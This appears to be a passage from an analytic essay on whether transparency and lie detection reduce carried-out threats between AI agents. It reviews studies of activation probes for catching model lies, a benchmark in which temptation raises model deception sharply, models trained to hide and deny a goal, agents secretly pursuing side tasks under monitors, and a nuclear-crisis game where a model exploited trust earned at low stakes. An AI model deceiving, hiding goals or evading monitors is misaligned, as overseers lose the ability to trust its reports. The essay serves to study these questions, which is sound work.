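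Researchers usually score a probe by how often it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect probe scores 100%. This score differs from the hit rate, which also depends on how many false alarms the user will accept.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on Phi-4, one of the models that played Among Us. They trained some of the probes on material unrelated to the game, such as answers to factual questions from a model told to pretend to be dishonest. These probes still picked out deceptive play with ranking scores of 95% to 99%. Their scores fell to about 65% when they had to classify every kind of move, most of which involved no speech, without the model's reasoning. Impostors and deceivers were also nearly the same group in this test, so a probe could have scored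 well by recognising the impostor's role instead of its lies. Even so, the probes did well in a game where the players themselves often missed the impostors.

Larger models' lies also seem to be easier to detect with probes. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Probes were right about half the time on the smallest models, which is no better than guessing. They were right 70% to 80% of the time on the larger ones, and more than 90% on a larger model with extra training in reasoning. In Among Us, models with that kind of training lied better, but here their lies were easier for probes to detect. However, the models argued for wrong answers only because they were asked to, and Boxo and colleagues concede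 that this may not be true deception.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (July 2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested a lie detector on models with up to 405 billion parameters. During training, a probe selected which of a model's answers to check carefully. They then measured the share of the trained model's answers that were deceptive and escaped the probe. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, this share fell from 34% for a model with one billion parameters to 14% for the largest, although they trained the largest only once.

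False alarms were rare when the probe was used on the kind of material it had been trained on. For models above one billion parameters, fewer than 3% of honest answers set it off at a hit rate of 90%. When the researchers trained the probe on different material, the false alarm rate for Qwen models rose above 30% at the same hit rate. At those rates, Bob would face about 60 bluffs instead of 10, and committed threateners would press about three buttons instead of 0.6. Bob has reason to worry, because few people will have trained a detector on threats like the one he is facing.

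Another finding from July looks worse for Bob. The researchers had instructed their models to tell most of the lies in the test, but the models told a few hundred others without instruction. When the probe compared a lie with an honest answer to the same question, it picked out the lie 90% to 100% of the time if the lie was instructed, but only 53% to 72% of the time if it was spontaneous. At its normal setting, the probe flagged only 9% of one model's spontaneous lies and 2% of another's. In the button example, a 9% hit rate with 5% false alarms would leave about 188 bluffs and 9.6 pressed buttons, almost the same as with no detector.

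The lies the probe missed were subtle, so Hollinsworth and colleagues don't conclude that the probe is broken. Some of these lies disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did. It is therefore unclear whether spontaneous lies are hard to detect because nobody ordered them or because they are mild. If mildness is the explanation, the finding matters less for threats, because a bluffer who says "I will press the button" is telling a blunt lie. The comparison also covers only two models.

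Some evidence suggests that spontaneous lies also differ from instructed ones inside the model. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on a model's spontaneous lies recognised its instructed lies almost perfectly. But on the harder task of telling apart kinds of deception, such as fabrication and omission, probes trained on instructed lies did no better than chance on spontaneous ones. If this holds more widely, developers could improve their detectors by collecting more spontaneous lies to train them on.

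The strongest results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), which trained probes on about 150,000 transcripts and tested them on nine models. In one test, AI agents worked on an ordinary task while secretly following instructions to do something else. After each step, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and used the probe to judge the answer. The best probe had a ranking score of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best AI monitor that read only the agents' actions. The gap was wider with false alarms limited to 1%. On one of the largest models, the best probe then caught at least 25 percentage points more of the suspect steps than a leading monitor. Every probe did far worse on the smallest models, and performance was still improving with more training data when the data ran out.

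Another of their tests comes close to Bob's problem. Two specially trained models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. Their transcripts had the same form, so nobody could have told the lies from the honest denials by reading them. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. With a detector that good, Bob would face about six bluffs, and the committed threateners would press a button only about once in every three rounds of 20 real threats.

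The same study also tested lies that nobody had instructed the models to tell, using the false answers that models from Chinese developers sometimes give to politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model, every kind of probe had a ranking score of at least 98%. The researchers kept only the most deceptive and the most truthful answers, so the lies were blatant. Together with the July result, this suggests that how blatant a lie is may matter more for detection than whether someone ordered it.

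A lie detector can miss a model's hidden goal. One of the models with such a goal had learned to steer business customers towards a particular company and to deny doing so. With customers on the free plan it behaved normally, but it still denied having the goal when they asked. The probe flagged only 2% of those denials. The researchers suggest that when the model is dealing with free-plan customers, it may not, in a sense, believe that it has the goal.

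A probe can detect only a conflict between what a model says and what it believes at that moment, but a threat is a claim about the future. If Alice sincerely expects to press the button but would back down when the time came, even a perfect lie detector will classify her threat as honest, and Bob will give in when he could have refused. As before, he would learn more by asking whether she has already committed herself to pressing it.

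Being able to tell a lie from an honest mistake would also help. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a pattern in a model's activations that appears when the model contradicts what it knows and is weaker when it is merely wrong. The pattern was just as clear when the model was told to make its lie convincing. This is weak evidence, because the models were small and each test used at most a few dozen facts.

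All these methods require access to the network, so Bob can't use a probe on Alice unless she, or whoever runs her, allows it. Without that permission, he has to judge her by her behaviour. The results therefore apply mainly to developers who monitor their own systems and to agents that have already agreed to be inspected.

We can't assume that this trend will continue for agents far more capable than today's. Researchers could train these probes because they knew which statements were false, and they may not know this for a system that understands much more than they do. *Telling FIBS* offers some hope, since its probes learned mainly from simple lies that could be identified from the transcript alone, but also recognised lies that couldn't. A bigger uncertainty is that the networks in these studies didn't design themselves and mostly had no opportunity to adapt to the probe. An agent that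 could redesign itself would take part in the arms race that Krebs and Dawkins described, and no experiment has yet tested whether probes would still work best on the largest systems under those conditions.

### Being able to deceive and being inclined to

Impostors in Among Us must deceive to win, so their ratings measure how well a model deceives, not how often it chooses to. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models choose to deceive, using 1,532 pairs of work assignments. Both versions of an assignment contained the same facts, but one added a temptation to deceive, such as pressure, a reward, a chance to escape notice, or a conflict between goals. A separate AI model judged whether each agent had misrepresented the facts.

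The temptations raised the rate of deception by an average of 42 percentage points across nine models. In long, multi-step assignments, Grok 4.5 deceived 3% of the time in the neutral version and more than 99% of the time in the version with the temptation. GPT 5.6-Sol, the most honest model under temptation in those assignments, rose from 1.5% to 48%.

More capable models weren't consistently more or less honest. On tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, models with higher scores on a similar benchmark tended to deceive less. In coding, higher-scoring models showed a slight tendency to deceive more. On long assignments, so many models deceived nearly every time that any effect of capability would be hard to see. These scores measure general competence, not skill at lying, so the study can't show whether models that are better at lying do it more often.

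A good record under ordinary conditions gives Bob only weak evidence about what an agent will do when it has something to gain. He also can't tell how seriously to take a detector's flag unless he knows whether the agent is tempted to deceive. Suppose a detector has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. If the agent deceives 3% of the time, nearly two-thirds of the flags will be false. If temptation raises that rate to 99%, almost none will be false.

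Deception was least common in software engineering. Under temptation, it occurred in 37% of those assignments, compared with 74% in medicine and the life sciences. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. The two kinds of work differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint that agents deceive less when others can check. This pattern fits the button example, where a good enough detector prevents most bluffs.

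The inclinations of today's models depend on their training, and different training might have produced different inclinations. The figures are therefore a poor guide to very capable agents. A very capable agent that already makes threats for gain has at least some motive to bluff, and its ability to bluff matters more than how honest the average model is.

### Finding hidden weapons

An adversary can search for a hidden weapon without the owner's consent, which makes hiding a weapon different from lying about intentions. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology has been helping the searchers. For most of the nuclear age, states protected their weapons by hiding them or putting them in hardened shelters. More accurate missiles now threaten the shelters, while better sensors and computer processing of their data make hidden and mobile weapons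 easier to find. Lieber and Press cite American success in tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War and the problem of locating North Korea's mobile missile launchers.

Edward Geist (2023), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, expects AI to make deception easier. A state can use AI to search large amounts of sensor data for launchers, but its rival can use AI to plan decoys and false signals that mislead the search. Geist thinks this could create more uncertainty in war rather than less. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubt that AI will let one nuclear power be confident of disarming another, partly because its target would take countermeasures.

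Lieber and Press describe sensors that already exist, while Geist mostly forecasts how the hiders will respond, so the evidence for a trend towards visibility is firmer. But weapons can become easier to find without becoming easy enough to destroy. Suppose a country hides 50 launchers among 1,000 similar trucks, and an attacker's sensors detect 90% of the launchers but mistake 5% of the trucks for launchers. The sensors pick out 45 launchers and 50 harmless trucks. The five launchers they miss could still destroy five cities. The same accuracy nearly ends bluffing in the button example, where the detector only has to make bluffing unprofitable, but an attacker who hopes to escape retaliation has to find almost every launcher.

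For very capable AI agents, the comparison probably holds for the physical part of their strength, because large data centres and power stations are hard to hide from satellites. But a good deal of an AI system's strength may lie in its software, which is much easier to hide. Its resolve would be harder still to observe, since a satellite photograph of the building that houses Alice's machine wouldn't show whether the machine will press the button.

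## Whether transparency leads to fewer executed threats

The main argument for openness is that a target who can tell real threats from bluffs no longer has to test them by refusing. In the earlier example of 1,000 button owners, making everyone's type visible cut the number of pressed buttons from ten to none. In the territorial dispute between A and B, war broke out 40% of the time when A had to guess B's costs, and never when A knew them.

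Clifton argues more cautiously that peaceful outcomes become possible, but not guaranteed, if both sides learn exactly how willing the other is to fight. The button example also assumes that 20 people were already committed before anyone could see their types. In reality, people decide whether to commit themselves, and they are more likely to do so if others will believe them.

### Credibility invites threats

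The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda for research on conflict between AI systems treats a one-off threat between rational agents as empty unless the threatener can commit to carrying it out. A commitment device that the target can inspect therefore makes the target less safe, because it makes the threat credible. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues discuss the danger that aggressive commitments will become more believable, and therefore more tempting, if AI systems can read one another's decision procedures.

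Suppose none of the 1,000 button owners is committed yet, but each could hand her button to a machine that presses it unless her target pays her $1,000. An owner who bluffs loses nothing by backing down. Of the 1,000 targets, 600 would pay someone who was certain to press otherwise, and 400 have a policy of never paying.

If nobody can prove anything, nobody builds a machine, because falsely claiming to have one works just as well and doesn't risk losing $500. The targets know this, so they ignore the claims. If the owners can prove that their machines are real but can't see which targets never pay, everyone builds one, because a machine earns $1,000 six times in ten and loses $500 four times in ten, an average gain of $400. If the owners can also see the targets' policies, they threaten only the 600 who will pay.

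| | Nobody is readable | Only threateners are readable | Both sides are readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines built | 0 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Payments | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Buttons pressed | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Total loss to targets | $0 | $4,600,000 | $600,000 |

So partial transparency can be worse than either none or full transparency. Clifton likewise argues that perfect commitment and disclosure might eliminate these causes of conflict, but small steps towards them could embolden threateners and increase the total damage. The support Clifton cites is unpublished modelling, so this is a warning about a possible outcome, without an estimate of its likelihood.

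Full transparency also leaves the targets $600,000 worse off than no transparency, even though nobody presses a button. But the 600 who pay could avoid that loss by adopting a policy of never paying, as long as Alice reads the policy before she builds her machine. It therefore matters a great deal whether threateners learn to prove their commitments before targets learn to prove their refusals. If they do, the world goes through the situation in the middle column.

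### Demands that can't both be met

Two agents who can prove everything about themselves may still fight. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, two AIs can each build a successor that will insist on 60% of the same resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has built, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same.

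Suppose the resource is worth $100. If neither AI locks in a demand, they split it evenly. If only one does, it gets $60 and the other accepts $40. If both do, they fight, and each ends with $20. Let *q* be the chance that the other AI locks in. Locking in yields 60 − 40*q* on average and waiting yields 50 − 10*q*, so locking in is better when *q* is below one third. If each AI locks in a third of the time, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and they fight one time in nine.

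The two AIs fight because each made its demand before the other's proof arrived, and by then neither could change course. This happens even though neither has hidden its strength or lied about its resolve. Faster verification would help, since an AI that saw the other's demand in time would settle for $40. But faster verification would also give each AI a reason to commit first, before thinking carefully about what to demand.

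According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI might not dare to promise to drop its demand if the other AI has made an incompatible one, even though such a promise might seem safer. If the other AI knows about the promise, it can lock in a high demand and wait for the first AI to back down.

An agent may prefer not to know what the other side has committed to. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) divides bargaining between agents into two phases. In the first, each agent can make commitments, prepare, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. The second phase begins once each agent knows which program the other will bargain with. The agents then state their demands, and if these are incompatible, each does what it said it would do if there was no deal.

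Suppose Alice needs time to commit to a sophisticated bargaining policy. Bob could rush to lock in a high demand, but this helps him only if she learns of it in time to give way. She can show him that rushing is pointless by closing the channel through which she would learn of his demand. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob may do the same, and then neither can see what the other has locked in.

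The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests a more careful commitment, in which each side binds itself to fight only if the other rejects a particular split. In the $100 example, the AIs average about $46.67 each when both lock in a third of the time. Both would therefore do better by committing to an even split, but a $53/$47 split in either direction would also leave both better off. If each proposes the version that favours itself, their commitments conflict again.

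### When doubt prevents an attack

Those arguments show how openness can fail to prevent conflict. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) go further in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, arguing that doubt can prevent it. In their model, a big power, A, faces a small power, B, that starts without advanced weapons.

1. B decides whether to try to build some. Trying is expensive and may fail.
2. B learns in private whether it succeeded, then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost very little.
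3. A decides whether to attack.

A may be a dove, which never wants to attack, or a hawk, which always does. It may also be an opportunist, which attacks B only if it thinks B is probably unarmed. B has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning it might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but can't tell whether B is crazy.

This last detail can stop the unravelling that economists would expect. An armed B has a reason to let inspectors in, because opportunists would then leave it alone. But A might take the display as a sign that B is crazy, and attack. It is therefore an equilibrium for B to keep inspectors out whether or not it has weapons, though it is also an equilibrium for B always to reveal what it has.

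To compare the two in a simplified example, suppose A is a dove 30% of the time, an opportunist 60% and a hawk 10%. B loses 100 if it is attacked while unarmed and 60 if it is attacked while armed. B also loses 5 by trying to arm, which works half the time. An opportunist gains 1 by attacking an unarmed B, loses 7 by attacking an armed one, and loses 4 by leaving an armed one alone. The chance that B is crazy is small enough to ignore in the arithmetic.

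If A always finds out what B has, an unarmed B faces a 70% chance of attack and an armed B only 10%, so B always tries to arm. If A never finds out, B's weapons can't deter A by being seen, and they help B only if A attacks. At a 25% risk of attack, they save B an average of 5, which equals the cost of the attempt, so B is willing to try only half the time. B is therefore armed a quarter of the time, which is just enough to leave opportunists undecided about attacking. A quarter of them attack, along with all the hawks.

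| | A always finds out | A never finds out |
|---|---|---|
| B tries to arm | always | half the time |
| B ends up armed | 50% | 25% |
| A attacks | 40% | 25% |
| An opportunist attacks an armed B | never | about 4% |
| B's average loss | 43 | 25 |
| An opportunist's average loss | 1.5 | 1 |

In this example, everyone does better when it is uncertain whether B is armed, including the opportunists, even though they sometimes attack an armed B by mistake. But if trying to arm cost B less than 2, B would try every time, with or without inspectors. Uncertainty would then no longer limit the spread of weapons, and the opportunists would prefer to know whether B is armed.

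Baliga and Sjöström also let A speak first. In some cases there is an equilibrium in which certain opportunists demand inspections, while hawks and doves send a conciliatory message. The demand makes B more likely to arm, because B expects A to find out if B is defenceless. Hawks and doves have already decided whether to attack, so they don't need inspections and only want B not to arm.

Doubt helps in this model because A can't commit to leaving an unarmed B alone. If A could, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices would allow, B could safely admit inspectors and would have less need for weapons. The model is therefore a better argument for secrecy between states than between agents that can make binding commitments. It also concerns surprise attacks, not threats made to extract something, so it doesn't show that a threatener's secrecy benefits anyone else.

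### Saddam Hussein's missing weapons

Baliga and Sjöström use Iraq as an example. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies to attack.

One of those enemies was Iran, which had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) says Saddam stayed ambiguous to keep Tehran off balance. It adds that he thought such weapons had helped save him in that war and had deterred the United States from removing him in 1991. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for the weapons after the invasion, also thought Saddam had Iran in mind. The Butler Eagle reports him as saying that Saddam knew of assessments that Iran might be developing weapons of its own, and "created a certain ambiguity" about Iraq's.

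But the same doubt affected the United States differently. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country in this position, with one adversary inclined to attack if it is weak and another inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Staying ambiguous can still be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. Saddam's ambiguity ended with the American-led invasion of March 2003. Iran didn't attack, though it might not have attacked anyway.

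It is also unclear how much of the ambiguity was deliberate. Saddam ordered the weapons destroyed in 1991 but, according to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, kept no records that could prove it to inspectors. When Iraq revealed more about its past programmes in 1995, including its biological weapons, inspectors and American leaders became more convinced that it was hiding something. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, adds that Saddam ordered full cooperation that August but his officials kept acting as if they had something to hide.

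Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that further revelations and further denials by Iraq's leaders both made other countries unlikely to lift sanctions. The leaders also had trouble controlling the officials responsible for carrying out their policy. On this account, Iraq was not so much bluffing skillfully as unable to prove its claims, because it had destroyed the evidence it needed.

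The case is weak evidence against openness, because Iraq never managed to be fully open and its partial openness in 1995 made others trust it less. The case does show the limits of Baliga and Sjöström's main model, in which doubt about a country's weapons deters an opportunist who would attack only a weak country. They also mention a possible "tough dove", which would leave an unarmed country alone but attack an armed one. Doubt about weapons can only provoke a tough dove, and the United States in 2003 resembled one more than it resembled an opportunist.

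### Three language models in 21 nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* offers some direct evidence about how AI systems respond to one another's credibility. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

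On every turn, each model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose what it would actually do, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time. Each could see how closely the other's actions had matched its announcements over the last five turns, and major betrayals stayed on the record for longer.

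| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Went further than announced | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Did less than announced | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Opponents' ratings of "highly credible" | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

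Claude's average combines two different patterns. At low stakes, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced and almost never did less, so its announcements indicated only the minimum it would do. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adjust. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, a short account of the study, quotes Claude reasoning before one such escalation that its opponents "likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses".

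GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned to ignore its threats. In one game with a deadline, Gemini cited this record and predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. Gemini had a complete record of GPT-5.2's actions but could not see the policy behind them. Before the deadline, an agent that holds back unless it faces permanent defeat looks exactly like one that always holds back. Bob faces the same problem if he has seen Alice make only small threats.

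Gemini followed something close to madman theory, and described its unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns. Opponents found it hard to predict, but they also trusted it least, and it won only 4 of its 12 games against other models. It was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war.

Payne concludes that high mutual credibility sped up escalation. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility. They reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Payne suggests that each side believed the other's threats and responded by escalating.

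The evidence for this finding is weak because the study compares only three games, one for each model against itself, and each pair played a different scenario. GPT-5.2 also had high credibility when it played itself, but that game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The two Geminis, which had low credibility, went nuclear on the first turn. These three games could equally support the conclusion that low credibility speeds up escalation.

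There is more data on explicit threats. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. The rate was 29% for Claude's threats and 27% for GPT-5.2's, although GPT-5.2 carried out its threats much less often. So a better record of carrying out threats made almost no difference to whether the opponent backed off immediately.

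The game's rules may partly explain this. The side that escalated further took territory from the other, so a model that gave in to a believable threat moved closer to defeat, whereas Bob keeps $9,000 if he pays Alice. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options. The main argument for openness is that a target who knows a threat is real will give in before anyone carries it out, but the models in this game had little reason to give in.

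The accidents are more informative about disclosure. When a model chose a nuclear-level move, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating it further than the model intended, and only that model knew this was an accident. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games, and accidents started two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Claude reasoned that an accident could serve as cover for a deliberate escalation. A model had no way to prove that a move was unintended, so an honest explanation might not have helped.

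Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, such as a fight for the regime's survival, so the study can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Newer models, which may behave differently, have since replaced all three. The simulation is good evidence that these models could exploit trust they had earned at low stakes, but much weaker evidence about whether agents that could prove their commitments would carry out fewer threats.

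### Less harmful conflict, whoever is bluffing

DiGiovanni models bargaining without private information and assumes that every commitment is fully believable. DiGiovanni accepts that real AI systems will have private information and make commitments that aren't fully believable, but doesn't expect this to change which remedies look most promising. The essay doesn't argue for this expectation in detail.

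One of those remedies is the safe Pareto improvement, which the Center on Long-Term Risk defines as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Surrogate goals, such as objecting to simulated clouds, are one example. In another, two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent.

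Such agreements don't require anyone to work out who is bluffing. If every Bob had a surrogate goal, the ten committed threateners whose targets refuse would still carry out their threats, but only by simulating clouds.

The two AIs that each demand $60 could settle a clash with a simulated war. If each had an even chance of winning, they would average $50 after a clash instead of $20. But each would then always get $10 more by locking in its demand than by waiting, so both would lock in every time. This is harmless while both accept the simulation, but an AI that has become used to demanding $60 will get into real fights with any agent that rejects it. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks others will join only if doing so doesn't lead to higher demands. Agents may also insist on different improvements, or rule them all out by making crude commitments too early.

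DiGiovanni's expectation seems more plausible for surrogate goals than for simulated wars. A simulated war must start from each side's true strength, which a weak side would exaggerate if nobody could check. A surrogate goal doesn't depend on knowing who would win. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests that a target could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has the goal without revealing how it would respond to a threat. Bob could then keep his willingness to pay private, but if he couldn't prove that he minded the clouds, Alice would keep threatening his money.
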